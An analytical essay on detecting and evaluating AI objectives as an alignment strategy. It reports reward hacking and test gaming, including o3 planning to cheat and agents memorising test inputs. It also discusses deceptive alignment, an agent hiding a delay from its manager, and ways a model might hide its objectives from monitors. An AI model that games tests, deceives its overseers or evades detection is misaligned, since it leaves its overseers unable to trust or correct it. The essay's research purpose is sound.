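# Detecting and Evaluating an AI System's Objectives as an Approach to Alignment

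## The problem and the proposal

Objective detection and evaluation is an approach to AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what their developers intend. An overseer (the person, team or system that trains an AI system, inspects it and can stop it) identifies the system's objective, works out what pursuing it would lead to, and shuts the system down if the outcome would be terrible. The researcher Paul Colognese put the idea in this form in 2023. Developers need such an approach because they create modern AI systems by training them, without writing in the aims directly, and then have to find out what aims the systems have.

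### How training selects a system

A neural network uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn inputs into outputs. During training, a program runs the network on examples, scores the outputs, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Training selects only for the score, which depends on what the overseer can observe. If a good system and one that merely looks good give the overseer the same observations, they get the same score, and training does not favour the good one.

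*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an early case in which a simulated claw was supposed to grab a ball while a human observer judged its attempts. The claw ended up hovering in front of the ball, which looked to the observer like a grab. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. The network need not be deceptive for this to happen. Rogero also cites a study in which image classifiers for pneumonia learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

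Coding agents are a more current example. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program. Developers usually score it by running automated tests on its proposed change (its patch). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) examined the logs of one of the team's models to see how it passed the tests. Overall, 59.99% of attempts passed, compared with 72.34% of those in which the agent retrieved an existing solution. A reward for passing tests therefore favours looking up the answer, although the correlation between retrieval and passing is weak (0.054). Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, at 47.29%, so the reward favours only the kinds of cheating that raise the pass rate.

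Many tasks have no tests to run, so developers often use a *reward model*, a second model that scores outputs so that people don't have to score each one. Its scores can be wrong in ways nobody planned. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company's models began using goblins and gremlins in their metaphors from GPT-5.1 onwards, because OpenAI had unknowingly given creature metaphors particularly high rewards when training an optional "Nerdy" personality. The habit then spread through *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Rogero explains that OpenAI fine-tuned new models on outputs from the old ones, including outputs with goblin metaphors.

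### Inner and outer alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two places where a trained system can diverge from what its developers wanted. *Outer alignment* is the match between the training criterion, which is used to score the system, and what the programmers want. The claw is a failure of outer alignment, because training rewarded the appearance of a grab. *Inner alignment* is the match between the training criterion and the criterion that the trained system itself uses.

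In their example of an inner failure, the reward is correct but the agent may learn the wrong goal from it. The agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and its reward is 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A reward for reaching anything red would give the same scores on these mazes, so training cannot separate an agent that heads for doors from one that heads for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door, or it may navigate just as competently to the red objects.

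The inner problem arises only if the trained system has a criterion of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a *mesa-optimizer*, meaning a learned model that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", since the model is an optimizer one level below the training process. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the idea with evolution, which selected organisms for genetic fitness and so produced human brains that make their own plans, including plans to have no children. They do not expect the analogy to hold up under close scrutiny, and they say the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimizers are very poorly understood.

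The case that worries them most is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system with the wrong objective behaves well during training because behaving well protects that objective. They illustrate it with a 3 × 3 grid. An agent starts in the bottom left corner and makes five runs. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The developers can modify it only after the first two runs. If the agent heads for B on the first run, the modification replaces its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on both of the first two runs, the developers see nothing to fix, and it can go to B on the remaining three. An agent that understands the set-up therefore goes to A until training ends.

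The agent can do this only if it has an objective that extends beyond the next modification, some model of what training rewards, and an expectation that the threat of modification will end. Hubinger and colleagues presented this in 2019 as a hypothetical, but if it happened, the first two runs would look just like those of an aligned agent.

### Detect, evaluate, shut down

In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, Colognese argues that an overseer needs three capabilities to be safe from a system of this kind. First, the overseer can detect every objective of any system that training produces, including objectives that develop after deployment, before the system achieves them. Second, the overseer can evaluate whether pursuing those objectives would lead to good, bad or irreversibly bad outcomes. Irreversibly bad outcomes include catastrophe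 and anything that takes away the overseer's power to intervene. Third, the overseer can shut the system down in time. Colognese argues that with all three, no system ever succeeds in pursuing an irreversibly bad objective, but this depends on premises about how objectives produce outcomes, and those premises need to be tested separately.

The systems in question are what he calls optimizing systems, meaning systems that reach outcomes by planning or problem-solving directed at an objective. (A footnote concedes that he "probably should have stuck with" the word mesa-optimizer.)

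He thinks detection will have to rely on *interpretability*, the study of what a network computes by examining its internals. Much of this work looks at *activations*, the numbers a network's units produce while it processes an input. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends, activations change with every input. For example, if a network steers a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese, a researcher can record its activations on many mazes and train a small model, called a probe, to predict from them where the cheese is. If the probe succeeds, the cheese's position can be recovered from inside the network, but it is harder to determine whether the network *uses* that information to choose a path.

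Colognese wrote the post during SERI MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers, with Evan Hubinger as his mentor. He called the approach "not novel" and cited two predecessors. In *Retargeting the search*, John Wentworth had imagined systems with a general-purpose search module and a slot that holds the current objective. An overseer who found the slot could then monitor the objective. Hubinger had already described a kind of transparency that would catch the precursors of deception during training. Colognese deliberately set practical questions aside and left "objective" undefined, relying on an intuitive notion for the time being. One reader objected that he assumed useful abilities instead of breaking them into parts. Colognese replied that he had meant to provide a broad framing for later work, and agreed that the post felt "a bit empty".

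The later work began with *High-level interpretability*, which he wrote with Arun Jose. Its working definition of an objective is the criterion that a system's internal action-selection mechanism uses to choose actions that lead to a target outcome, the state of the world that the objective points to. The paper also describes a weaker use of detection that may be more practical, in which an overseer can locate a system's objective but cannot read it. If the system has been pursuing something good and the information that its objective uses then changes significantly, the overseer can shut the system down and investigate by other means. This requires much less than translating the objective into words, though the overseer must know that the system was fine to begin with.

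Even perfect detection would not settle which objectives an AI should have. The proposal leaves that decision to whoever can shut the system down. In a comment on the agenda, Colognese wrote that ideal methods would solve the inner alignment problem, and that governance would then have to regulate which objectives anyone may put into an AI.

### Two questions about one system

An overseer might ask two questions that are easy to confuse. One is what objective the AI system is pursuing. The other is whether a particular output satisfied the stated goal, meaning whatever a user, developer or instruction asked for.

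Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, but the agent's objective is to pass the tests. On Monday, the easiest way to pass them is to fix the bug, so the agent fixes it. The output fully satisfies the developer's goal, even though the agent was not aiming at that goal. On Tuesday, there is another bug, and the easiest way to pass is to recognise the test inputs and return the expected answers. The agent's objective has not changed and the tests pass again, but the bug remains. An overseer who had checked only Monday's patch, however carefully, would have had no warning. Conversely, an agent can aim to fix a bug and fail because the bug is hard.

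Tuesday's patch has real counterparts. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, each with a written specification and a set of visible tests. They kept back a second set of tests that combine the same features in realistic ways and add no new requirements. In a database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining and grouping separately, and the hidden ones check queries that do both. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

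Δ = (pass rate on visible tests) − (pass rate on hidden tests)

All the agents scored close to perfect on the visible tests. The hidden tests revealed differences between them, with gaps of up to 21 percentage points on tasks under 10,000 lines of code and up to 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. When asked for a compiler, one agent produced a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs.

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, which seems too quick. The memorising table is hard to explain any other way, but an agent that honestly tried to build a database and lacked the skill to make the parts fit together would also show a gap. Zhao and colleagues also found larger gaps in weaker models, as one would expect if part of the gap is lack of skill. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removed that ambiguity with coding tasks that no honest solution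 can pass, so that every pass implies cheating. On these tasks the trend reversed, and stronger models generally cheated more. The two results probably do not conflict, because a low score on hidden tests shows that the work fell short without showing what the agent was aiming at, so the benchmarks probably measure different things.

The two questions can have different answers within a single conversation, as METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) showed with o3, an OpenAI model of that year. METR, an independent evaluator, caught o3 planning to cheat on a coding task and asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10. (On some other tasks, it reliably judged its cheating to be in line with what users wanted.) METR also tested whether changing the instructions would change o3's behavior. With the original instructions, o3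 planned to cheat in 80% of runs on one task. The figure was still 80% when METR added a request not to cheat, and 95% when it added a request to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended. METR made only 20 runs per prompt, so the differences mean little. But if o3 had been aiming to follow the instructions, these changes should have clearly reduced its cheating.

Checking outputs is already hard. Zhao and colleagues point out that agents now write more code than any developer can review. *Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let people supervise work too long or too difficult to check unaided, usually with help from other AI systems. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* lists "AI-assisted human evaluation" as part of OpenAI's research strategy. The Qwen Team built a small working example, an AI judge that explores a coding task's files, reads the tests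 and reports whether they measure what the instructions ask for. Compared with human annotators, its best version scored about 81 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how often its positive verdicts are right with how many true cases it finds. Such a tool helps people check outputs but does not inspect an AI system's objective.

An overseer has three sources of evidence about an AI system's objectives. The first is *behaviour*, what the system does across many situations, including some the overseer designs so that different objectives would lead to different actions. The second is the system's *internals*, its weights and activations. The third is *self-report*, its answers when asked what it is aiming at or whether its work did what the user wanted.

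## Would detection, evaluation and shutdown be enough?

In *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, Colognese divides the alignment problem into two parts. Part (a) requires that the systems a training process produces never successfully pursue an irreversibly bad objective, in training or in deployment. Part (b) requires that they pursue good objectives and "rarely" pursue bad ones. He offers detection, evaluation and shutdown as a solution to part (a) only.

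The two parts differ in how much failure they tolerate. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar distinction between low-stakes settings, where no single action is catastrophic and good average performance is enough, and high-stakes settings, where the worst case matters. Part (a) must hold even in the worst case, so one failure breaks it. Part (b) allows some failures, because the overseer may need to watch systems pursue bad objectives to learn what to train against, and because it may be impossible to guarantee that they never will. An overseer who has secured part (a) can accept these failures, since they can always shut a system down and retrain it.

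### The premises of the argument

Besides the three capabilities, the argument for part (a) depends on the premise that a system successfully pursuing an objective has that objective before it brings about the outcome. Otherwise, the overseer would have nothing to detect in time to prevent it.

With that premise, part (a) follows. But part (a) is about objectives, and an overseer ultimately cares about outcomes. To connect the two, Colognese assumes that an optimizing system reaches an outcome by means of an internal objective, without which the outcome would not have happened. He also assumes that an overseer loses control of a system, for example through deception, only if the system has an objective that corresponds to that loss. He doubts that either assumption holds exactly as stated, and he acknowledges that his solution would prevent only those bad outcomes that a system was aiming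 at.

### Bad outcomes without a bad objective

Colognese starts from the intuition that some outcomes, such as a finished factory or a new scientific discovery, are so unlikely to happen by chance that a system has to plan to achieve them. This is plausible for factories, but less so for catastrophes. Far more arrangements of steel and concrete make a ruin than a working factory, so a system could easily destroy a factory without aiming to.

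Accidents of this kind may be common. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave language models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split their errors into two components:

error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues divide a model's error into bias, the part that is consistent across attempts, and variance, the part that changes. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and a model whose errors are all inconsistent scores 1. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the more incoherent their errors became. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions and less coherent on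 the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The measure does not fully separate failures caused by an objective from other failures. An agent with a fixed objective and too little skill will fail differently each time, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question is not trying to get it wrong. But if a failure often disappears when the model tries again, the model's objective did not determine it, and an overseer who knew the objective perfectly would not have predicted it. This is a real gap in the proposal, although the evidence comes from 2025 models doing test tasks, and nobody knows what proportion of catastrophic failures would be of this kind.

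Side effects are a slightly different problem. Suppose a coding agent's objective is to pass its tests, and it deletes a shared database to free up disk space. The overseer can easily detect this objective, but it includes nothing about databases. Colognese's evaluation step covers this case because it includes the consequences of pursuing the objective. But the evaluator then has to predict everything the agent might do along the way, which is much harder than identifying its objective.

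Evaluating systems one at a time can also miss what they do together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) includes case studies of the Flash Crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes as automated traders reacted to one another, and of collusion among pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. An overseer who inspected any one of these programs would probably have found an ordinary objective, such as getting a good price for its owner. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes miscoordination, in which agents fail to cooperate even though their objectives are shared or aligned. In that case, an overseer could identify and approve every agent's objectives and still get a bad outcome.

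Colognese could answer that his proposal doesn't have to address any of this, since he promised to stop only the bad outcomes that a system aims at. That's fair, but it means that "solution to the alignment problem" covers less than the phrase suggests.

### Is there enough time?

Colognese's fullest argument that objectives exist before outcomes is in a later post, *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*. To choose actions that lead to a target, a system must use some information about the target, or it could not tell useful actions from useless ones. A thermostat, for instance, must contain the target temperature to select heating or cooling. A system that plans by simulating the results of its options needs some way to recognise the target result. Since the system uses this information to choose its actions, the information exists before the outcome does, and an overseer could in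 principle find it.

This shows that the information comes first, but not by how much. The overseer needs

time to detect + time to evaluate + time to shut down < time until a shutdown no longer helps

and that deadline can fall long before the system reaches its target. If a system copies itself onto outside computers as a step in a ten-year plan, the overseer has until the copying, not ten years.

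There is some reason to expect ample time for detection and shutdown in systems like AutoGPT, which chain together many calls to a language model to work on longer tasks. In *Aligned AI via monitoring objectives in AutoGPT-like systems*, Colognese argues that a system pursuing an outcome in the world has to act, look at the result and adjust, so it must pass information about its objective from one call to the next, normally as text that an overseer can read. He assumes that a single call could not both develop an objective and achieve it. That seems right for carrying out a business plan, but a single call could issue a command that deletes a company's records.

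Objectives can also change after deployment. Colognese mentions that a system may then need to learn new *instrumental* objectives, which it pursues because they help it achieve something else. A check before deployment cannot find an objective that does not exist yet, and an overseer who scans once an hour can miss one that the system forms and achieves in ten minutes.

Deception is probably the hardest case for timing. Colognese assumes that a system that successfully deceives its overseer must have an objective to do so. But *Truth and Advantage*, an essay responding to a draft on AI safety, points out that whether deception would help a system is a fact about the world, not about the system. Suppose an agent's only objective is to finish a project, and its manager would cancel the project if told of a delay. Hiding the delay would serve the objective even before the agent realizes this.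 Once it does, it can plan the deception and send a misleading report within a minute. An overseer who inspected the agent the day before would have found only the objective of finishing the project, and would have had to foresee what that objective would lead to with this manager.

In *The “big red button” is too late* (2018), Arnold and Scheutz object to relying on an emergency stop and argue that people have to monitor a learning system while it learns, interacts and intervenes in the world. Colognese's overseer does monitor the system during learning, so the objection only partly applies. They also argue that safety must go beyond avoiding disaster, because many social settings demand consistently safe, legal and moral behaviour. Colognese leaves most of this broader kind of safety to part (b).

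### Keeping control

The argument requires an overseer who can still shut the system down. Colognese tries to ensure this by defining the removal of that power as irreversibly bad. If a system aims to disable the off-switch, the overseer detects this and uses the switch while it still works. He concludes that the overseer keeps control "unless it loses this capability for other reasons (such as losing the off-switch)".

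The definition adds little to the guarantee, because it only requires the overseer to treat an attack on the off-switch as irreversibly bad, which hardly anyone would dispute. The guarantee depends mainly on the factual assumption that overseers lose control only to systems that aim to take it, and the same counterexamples apply as before. An agent clearing disk space might delete the password that the monitoring team needs. A hospital might come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody would dare to use a working off-switch, because switching the system off would kill patients. Colognese's "other reasons" cover both cases, but then the guarantee is only that the overseer keeps control unless something other than a hostile objective takes it away.

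He also counts deceptive behaviour as irreversibly bad. A single lie is usually reversible, but the classification makes some sense if deception would stop the overseer from detecting anything else.

Colognese accepts that a capable system might hide its objectives from interpretability tools. He argues that the overseer must detect a deceptive objective and shut the system down before it can do this. The tools therefore have to work before the system becomes good at hiding, and the overseer has to use them throughout training.

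Even then, a system may become hard to read without having any objective to deceive. In his post on AutoGPT-like systems, Colognese notes that GPT-4 seemed able to compress and decompress prompts. If developers train a whole chain of model calls to perform better, the calls may learn to exchange information in a form that people cannot read, because it is more efficient. The overseer would then have no earlier deceptive objective to catch.

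A system that does try to hide may not need long to succeed. According to Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), a deceptive model would not need to know how its own thoughts are encoded. It could make its deception harder to find by deciding to behave well until something very strange happens, or by not thinking about deception very often.

Overseers also cannot assume that a detection method will keep working. *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems may become harder to audit before release, monitor in operation and investigate after an incident.

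### Finding every objective

Suppose a system has 20 objectives, and the overseer finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The probability that it finds all of them is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

so it misses at least one almost two times in three. To find all 20 with probability 0.95, it would have to find each one with probability of about 0.997.

Most missed objectives may be harmless. If only one of the system's 20 objectives is irreversibly bad, the overseer has a 5% chance of missing it. If three are, the chance of missing at least one is about 14%. But the overseer doesn't know in advance which objectives matter, and 5% is a high risk when the outcome is a catastrophe. Across 50 systems with one such objective each, the chance of at least one miss is about 92%.

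In practice the detections would not be independent. An overseer who uses the same tool for everything will probably find many objectives together or miss many together, which makes a complete search more likely. If the misses always coincide, the overseer finds all 20 objectives with probability 0.95 and none with probability 0.05. Dependence can also make a complete search less likely. Investigators with limited time may follow up one objective and neglect another, or a strong objective may mask a weak one. At the extreme, the overseer could find each objective 95% of the time but never find all 20, because it misses exactly one in every system, a different one each time.

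Scanning twice helps only if the second scan can find objectives that the first missed. If the two scans miss objectives independently, together they would find each objective with probability 0.9975, and all 20 with probability 0.95.

The simple calculation also assumes that every objective is equally easy to find, which is probably its most dangerous assumption. An overseer could average a 95% detection rate by always finding 19 harmless objectives while never finding the one deceptive objective that matters.

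### Getting good objectives

An overseer could fully satisfy part (a) by shutting down every system it trained, but it would then have no system to use. Part (b) therefore requires something more, and Colognese offers two alternatives.

With *objective writing*, the overseer writes objectives directly into a system and deletes any that it doesn't want. This would be easiest if the system had a replaceable slot for its objective, as Wentworth imagined. It requires more than detection, because the overseer has to know how to change an objective.

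With *objective selection pressure*, the overseer uses training to favour systems with good objectives. This selects for good objectives only in the situations that training covers. If the system later develops a bad objective in deployment, the overseer shuts it down and retrains it with the new situations included. Part (a) makes this trial and error acceptable, since no single error is irreversible.

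The obvious way to apply this pressure is to reward systems in which the detector finds good objectives, but training against a detector can teach a system to evade it instead of acquiring better objectives. Selection pressure can then damage part (a) as well as fail to deliver part (b), because the overseer can no longer see the system's bad objectives. An overseer who keeps the detector out of training avoids this, but then has to select on behaviour, which brings back all the problems that made detection necessary. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, suggests more hopefully that detection methods could help produce alignment as well as catch misalignment, if they stay reliable under adversarial pressure.

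Detection would also leave parts of the training problem unsolved. Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) lists difficulties that include evaluating behaviour accurately, getting good behaviour in training, limits on the available data, systems that work against their tests, and the opacity of AI cognition. Perfect detection would remove the opacity and much of the danger from systems that work against their tests, but the overseer would still have to judge behaviour accurately and find suitable training data.

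Both of Colognese's alternatives require the overseer to monitor the system for as long as it runs. He adds a further capability, *future objective guarantees*, that would let the overseer stop monitoring. The overseer could verify whether a system will pursue bad objectives later in deployment, or will keep its current good *terminal* objectives, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The overseer would then no longer need the power to shut the system down. Colognese thinks people will eventually need such guarantees to build what he calls a "Sovereign AI", which acts on good objectives without human oversight.

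This is a much stronger demand than detecting existing objectives, because a guarantee has to cover objectives the system has not yet formed, in situations nobody has yet seen. An overseer with an off-switch can also correct a mistake about a merely bad objective later, but loses that ability if it gives up the switch because of a mistaken guarantee.

### Hubinger's tech tree

Hubinger's 2022 post arranges the problems of interpretability into eight levels, with the later ones generally harder. *Best-case* transparency means picking a piece of a model and understanding what it does. *Worst-case* transparency means answering questions about the whole model, such as whether a certain property exists anywhere in it. Detecting every objective clearly requires worst-case transparency, but most work at the time was of the best-case kind.

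The levels also differ in what the tools have to withstand. A tool is *robust to training* if it still gives correct answers after developers train a model on its output. In Hubinger's example, a tool shows that a model cares about gold coins. If developers train the model until the tool stops showing this, the model should actually no longer care about them. At level 6, researchers have worst-case tools that are robust to training, but these need only work on models that are not deceptive. Level 7 requires tools that can detect deception even when a model is trying to evade them. Level 8 requires tools that developers can also use to train the deception away.

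Colognese identifies his approach with level 6, but it seems to require level 7, because his detection capability covers all the objectives of any system that training produces, including deceptive systems. Hubinger expects level 7 to be harder because the adversary is a model that may be as intelligent as the people inspecting it. The adversary at level 6 is gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps, which he regards as simple and fairly easy to understand. He acknowledges the counterargument that gradient descent has more direct access to the network's internals and usually far more computing power. Without level 7, an overseer cannot tell whether its model is deceptive, and so cannot tell whether its weaker tools are enough.

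Hubinger's way around this is *precursor checking*. The overseer looks for something a model must have before it can become deceptive, and uses training to keep that out. One candidate is long-term planning, since a model that optimizes only for its next step has little reason to behave well in training now for a benefit later. The overseer then never has to inspect a deceptive model, so level 6 tools might be enough. As Hubinger says, this works only if a model can't become deceptive without the precursor. Even a model that plans only for the short term might be deceptive, because it could cooperate with future versions of itself and so behave as if it had a long horizon.

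The idea is related to what Hubinger calls *acceptability*. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, he follows the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in looking for a standard such that "we can be happy" with any model that always meets it and earns a high reward on average. This closely resembles Colognese's two parts, a strict requirement for the worst case and a looser one for ordinary performance. Colognese suggests that monitoring objectives during training could serve as the acceptability check, with the objective to be deceptive as the precursor to look for.

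An objective to deceive looks like a poor choice of precursor, because a model that has one is already close to deceiving, if not already doing it, which leaves the overseer almost no margin. If the model learns to hide the objective before the next check, the check will miss it. The agent with the delayed project has no such objective until an opportunity comes up. A property that appears much earlier, such as planning beyond the next step, would give the overseer more warning, but ruling it out would also exclude many useful systems.

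Other proposals face the same difficulties as Colognese's. *AI Oversight*, a topic page on the forum LessWrong, describes oversight as using something with access to a model's internals to check that the model isn't misaligned, even if its behaviour in training looks fine. According to the page, nine of the 11 proposals in an overview of ways to build safe advanced AI have basically this structure.

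### Permitting only what the overseer can evaluate

Colognese also considers an overseer who can detect every objective but can evaluate only some of them. This overseer could permit only objectives it can evaluate as good, and shut a system down whenever it begins to pursue one it can't evaluate. He thinks this might still be useful if systems with simple, identifiable objectives could do productive work.

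The change is sensible because uncertainty now leads to a shutdown instead of a gamble. It doesn't help with detection, though, since the rule can't stop an objective the overseer hasn't found. It also helps less with evaluation than one might hope, because "Finish the project" is about as simple as an objective can be, and it was enough to produce the misleading report.

The rule could also interrupt many tasks. Suppose the overseer can evaluate 98% of the new objectives a system forms while working, and finds all of those good. If the system forms 30 new objectives during a task, it has only about a 55% chance of finishing without a shutdown. Developers would be under pressure to relax the rule or to count fewer things as objectives.

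The reader who criticised Colognese for assuming useful abilities called the post "a castle in the air". Besides wanting smaller pieces, the reader wanted a way to find out if an assumed ability was too hard to achieve, or didn't even make sense, so that researchers could assume something else. Colognese accepted much of this, and added that the effort could have been better spent elsewhere. He was perhaps too hard on himself, since writing the abilities down lets researchers see which of them fail. But the criticism is right that the argument gives no reason to think anyone can have these abilities. In Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight*, whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to is still among the questions that overseers would *ideally* like to ask.

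The worry about abilities that don't make sense applies most directly to detecting "all" of a system's objectives. The calculation above assumed there were 20. For a real network, nobody can say whether the number is one, 20 or several thousand without first deciding what counts as an objective.

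## What counts as an objective

Researchers have offered several incompatible definitions of an objective, and the number of objectives a network has depends on which one is used. A detector built on one definition would search a network's activations, while a detector built on another would need only a record of the network's actions, and the two could list different objectives for the same network.

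The coding agent that passes its tests by returning memorised answers shows how an objective differs from things people confuse with it. The developer's *stated goal* was to fix the bug. The *reward function*, the rule that scored the agent during training, rewarded passing tests. It is part of the training process, and the trained agent need not contain a copy of it. The agent's *behaviour* is the patch it writes, and several different objectives can sometimes produce the same patch. If the agent reads the test files to learn what they check, that is an *instrumental subgoal*, which it would drop if the knowledge no longer helped it pass. A *preference* is a tendency to choose one option over another. The agent might reliably choose a world without software bugs in a questionnaire but never act on that preference while coding.

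### Criteria, searches and world states

The working definition, from Colognese and Jose, is that an objective is the criterion a system uses to select its actions. The mechanism that applies this criterion may compare many options or follow a simple rule. A chess engine's criterion is its evaluation function, which scores each position the engine considers. A thermostat's criterion is the temperature it is set to.

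A detector built on this definition would first find the part of the network that selects actions, then search it for information about the target. Colognese and Jose had no method for the first step, even in a small maze-solving network, so they guessed from the network's layout that selection happens in the middle and later layers. They also concede that the properties they list are too weak to distinguish an objective from other information the network uses to select actions. For example, a mouse in a maze needs to know where both the walls and the cheese are, but only the cheese is its target.

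Hubinger and colleagues use a narrower definition, which covers only systems that run an explicit search, as a mesa-optimizer does. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't qualify because only its designer ran a search. A detector based on this definition would look for a part that produces candidate plans and a part that scores them, and the scoring part would be the objective. Some networks have these parts by design. For example, TreeQN, a network that learns to choose actions, searches a tree of possible future states before it acts.

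This definition gives the overseer something specific to find. But a system could cause the same harm through learned rules, without any search, and the detector would find nothing. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search is enough to produce a coherent objective, but they say it is unclear whether it is either necessary or sufficient.

A reader of Colognese's proposal suggested instead that an objective is a future state of the world, or a probability distribution over such states, represented in the system's world model (its internal picture of how things are and how they change). This would make evaluation much easier, since the overseer could read the outcome directly. But the detector would also have to identify which state the system is steering towards, because a world model contains many states that the system merely predicts or tries to prevent. The reader added that in a large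 language model, the world model and the planning may be so hard to separate that finding the target would require understanding the entire network. The definition also fits some objectives badly, such as "never lie", which constrains every action and isn't captured well by any final state of the world.

### The goal that best predicts behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, even if they could not find the goal as a part inside the system. This view is known as the *intentional stance*. Hubinger and colleagues define a related notion, the *behavioral objective*, as whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize. They distinguish it from the objective inside the system because almost anything has a behavioral objective. For example, a bottle cap can be described as perfectly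 optimizing for behaving like a bottle cap, but that description is uninformative.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). MEG measures how much better an observer can predict a system's decisions by assuming that the system pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. In the paper's example, a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The proposed goal is a *utility function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

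The goal alone does not predict what the mouse does, because a mouse can pursue cheese well or badly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level they take the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that they assume as little as possible about the mouse. For a single decision this gives

P(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s])

where s is what the mouse observes, d is its move, E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of that move, and the sum runs over every move d′ it could make. The number β represents competence. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and with a very large β it almost always makes the best move. The measure uses whichever β predicts the real mouse best:

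MEG = max over β of the average of [log P(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible moves. For a series of decisions, the terms are added up.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69, so MEG is about 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two moves. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets the maximum, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a change of sign would mark such a mouse as negatively goal-directed, but they leave out the sign change for simplicity.

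If the overseer doesn't know the goal, it can choose some variables and look for the utility function over them that gives the highest goal-directedness score. The score depends heavily on that choice of variables. If they include the system's own actions, any system that never acts randomly gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say it would not be very insightful to measure a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. The overseer would have to measure effects of the text instead, and if it overlooks the effect the system is aiming at, the score may be misleadingly low.

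A goal that predicts a system's behavior well can still be the wrong one. In a small simulated world with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy (the rule for choosing actions) for each size. As the region grew, MEG measured against the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, while MEG measured against the best utility function their program could find stayed between 32.1 and 35.4. The policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the actual one predicted it better. An overseer who took the best predictor to be the objective would have been slightly wrong here, and could be badly wrong in a new environment where the nearest goal squares are somewhere else.

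### Systems that would have acted differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. It contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would have been the same size even if the pipe had been wider.

Their mouse starts in the middle of three squares, on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75, and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

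pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70

and going left gets it with probability 0.30. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1 and lets the mouse learn about it, a mouse that is after the cheese will start going left. The test for such an influence is whether

P(rule | do(q = 0.9)) ≠ P(rule | do(q = 0.1))

where "rule" is the mouse's way of choosing and "do" means that the experimenter sets the value, holding the other conditions fixed.

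A further experiment separates what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, its position mattered only as a means. The mouse still adapts to changes in the cheese when nothing further depends on getting it, so the cheese counts as the objective. As a check, the experimenter cuts off all effects of the mouse's moves, which should make the adaptation disappear.

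MEG has more trouble with this distinction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if every effect of a decision on a target T passes through some intermediate variables S, then

MEG for T ≤ MEG for S

so the system looks at least as goal-directed towards the means as towards the end. They present this partly as good news, because an observer can find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the long term. But the overseer can't tell from the score alone where the chain ends.

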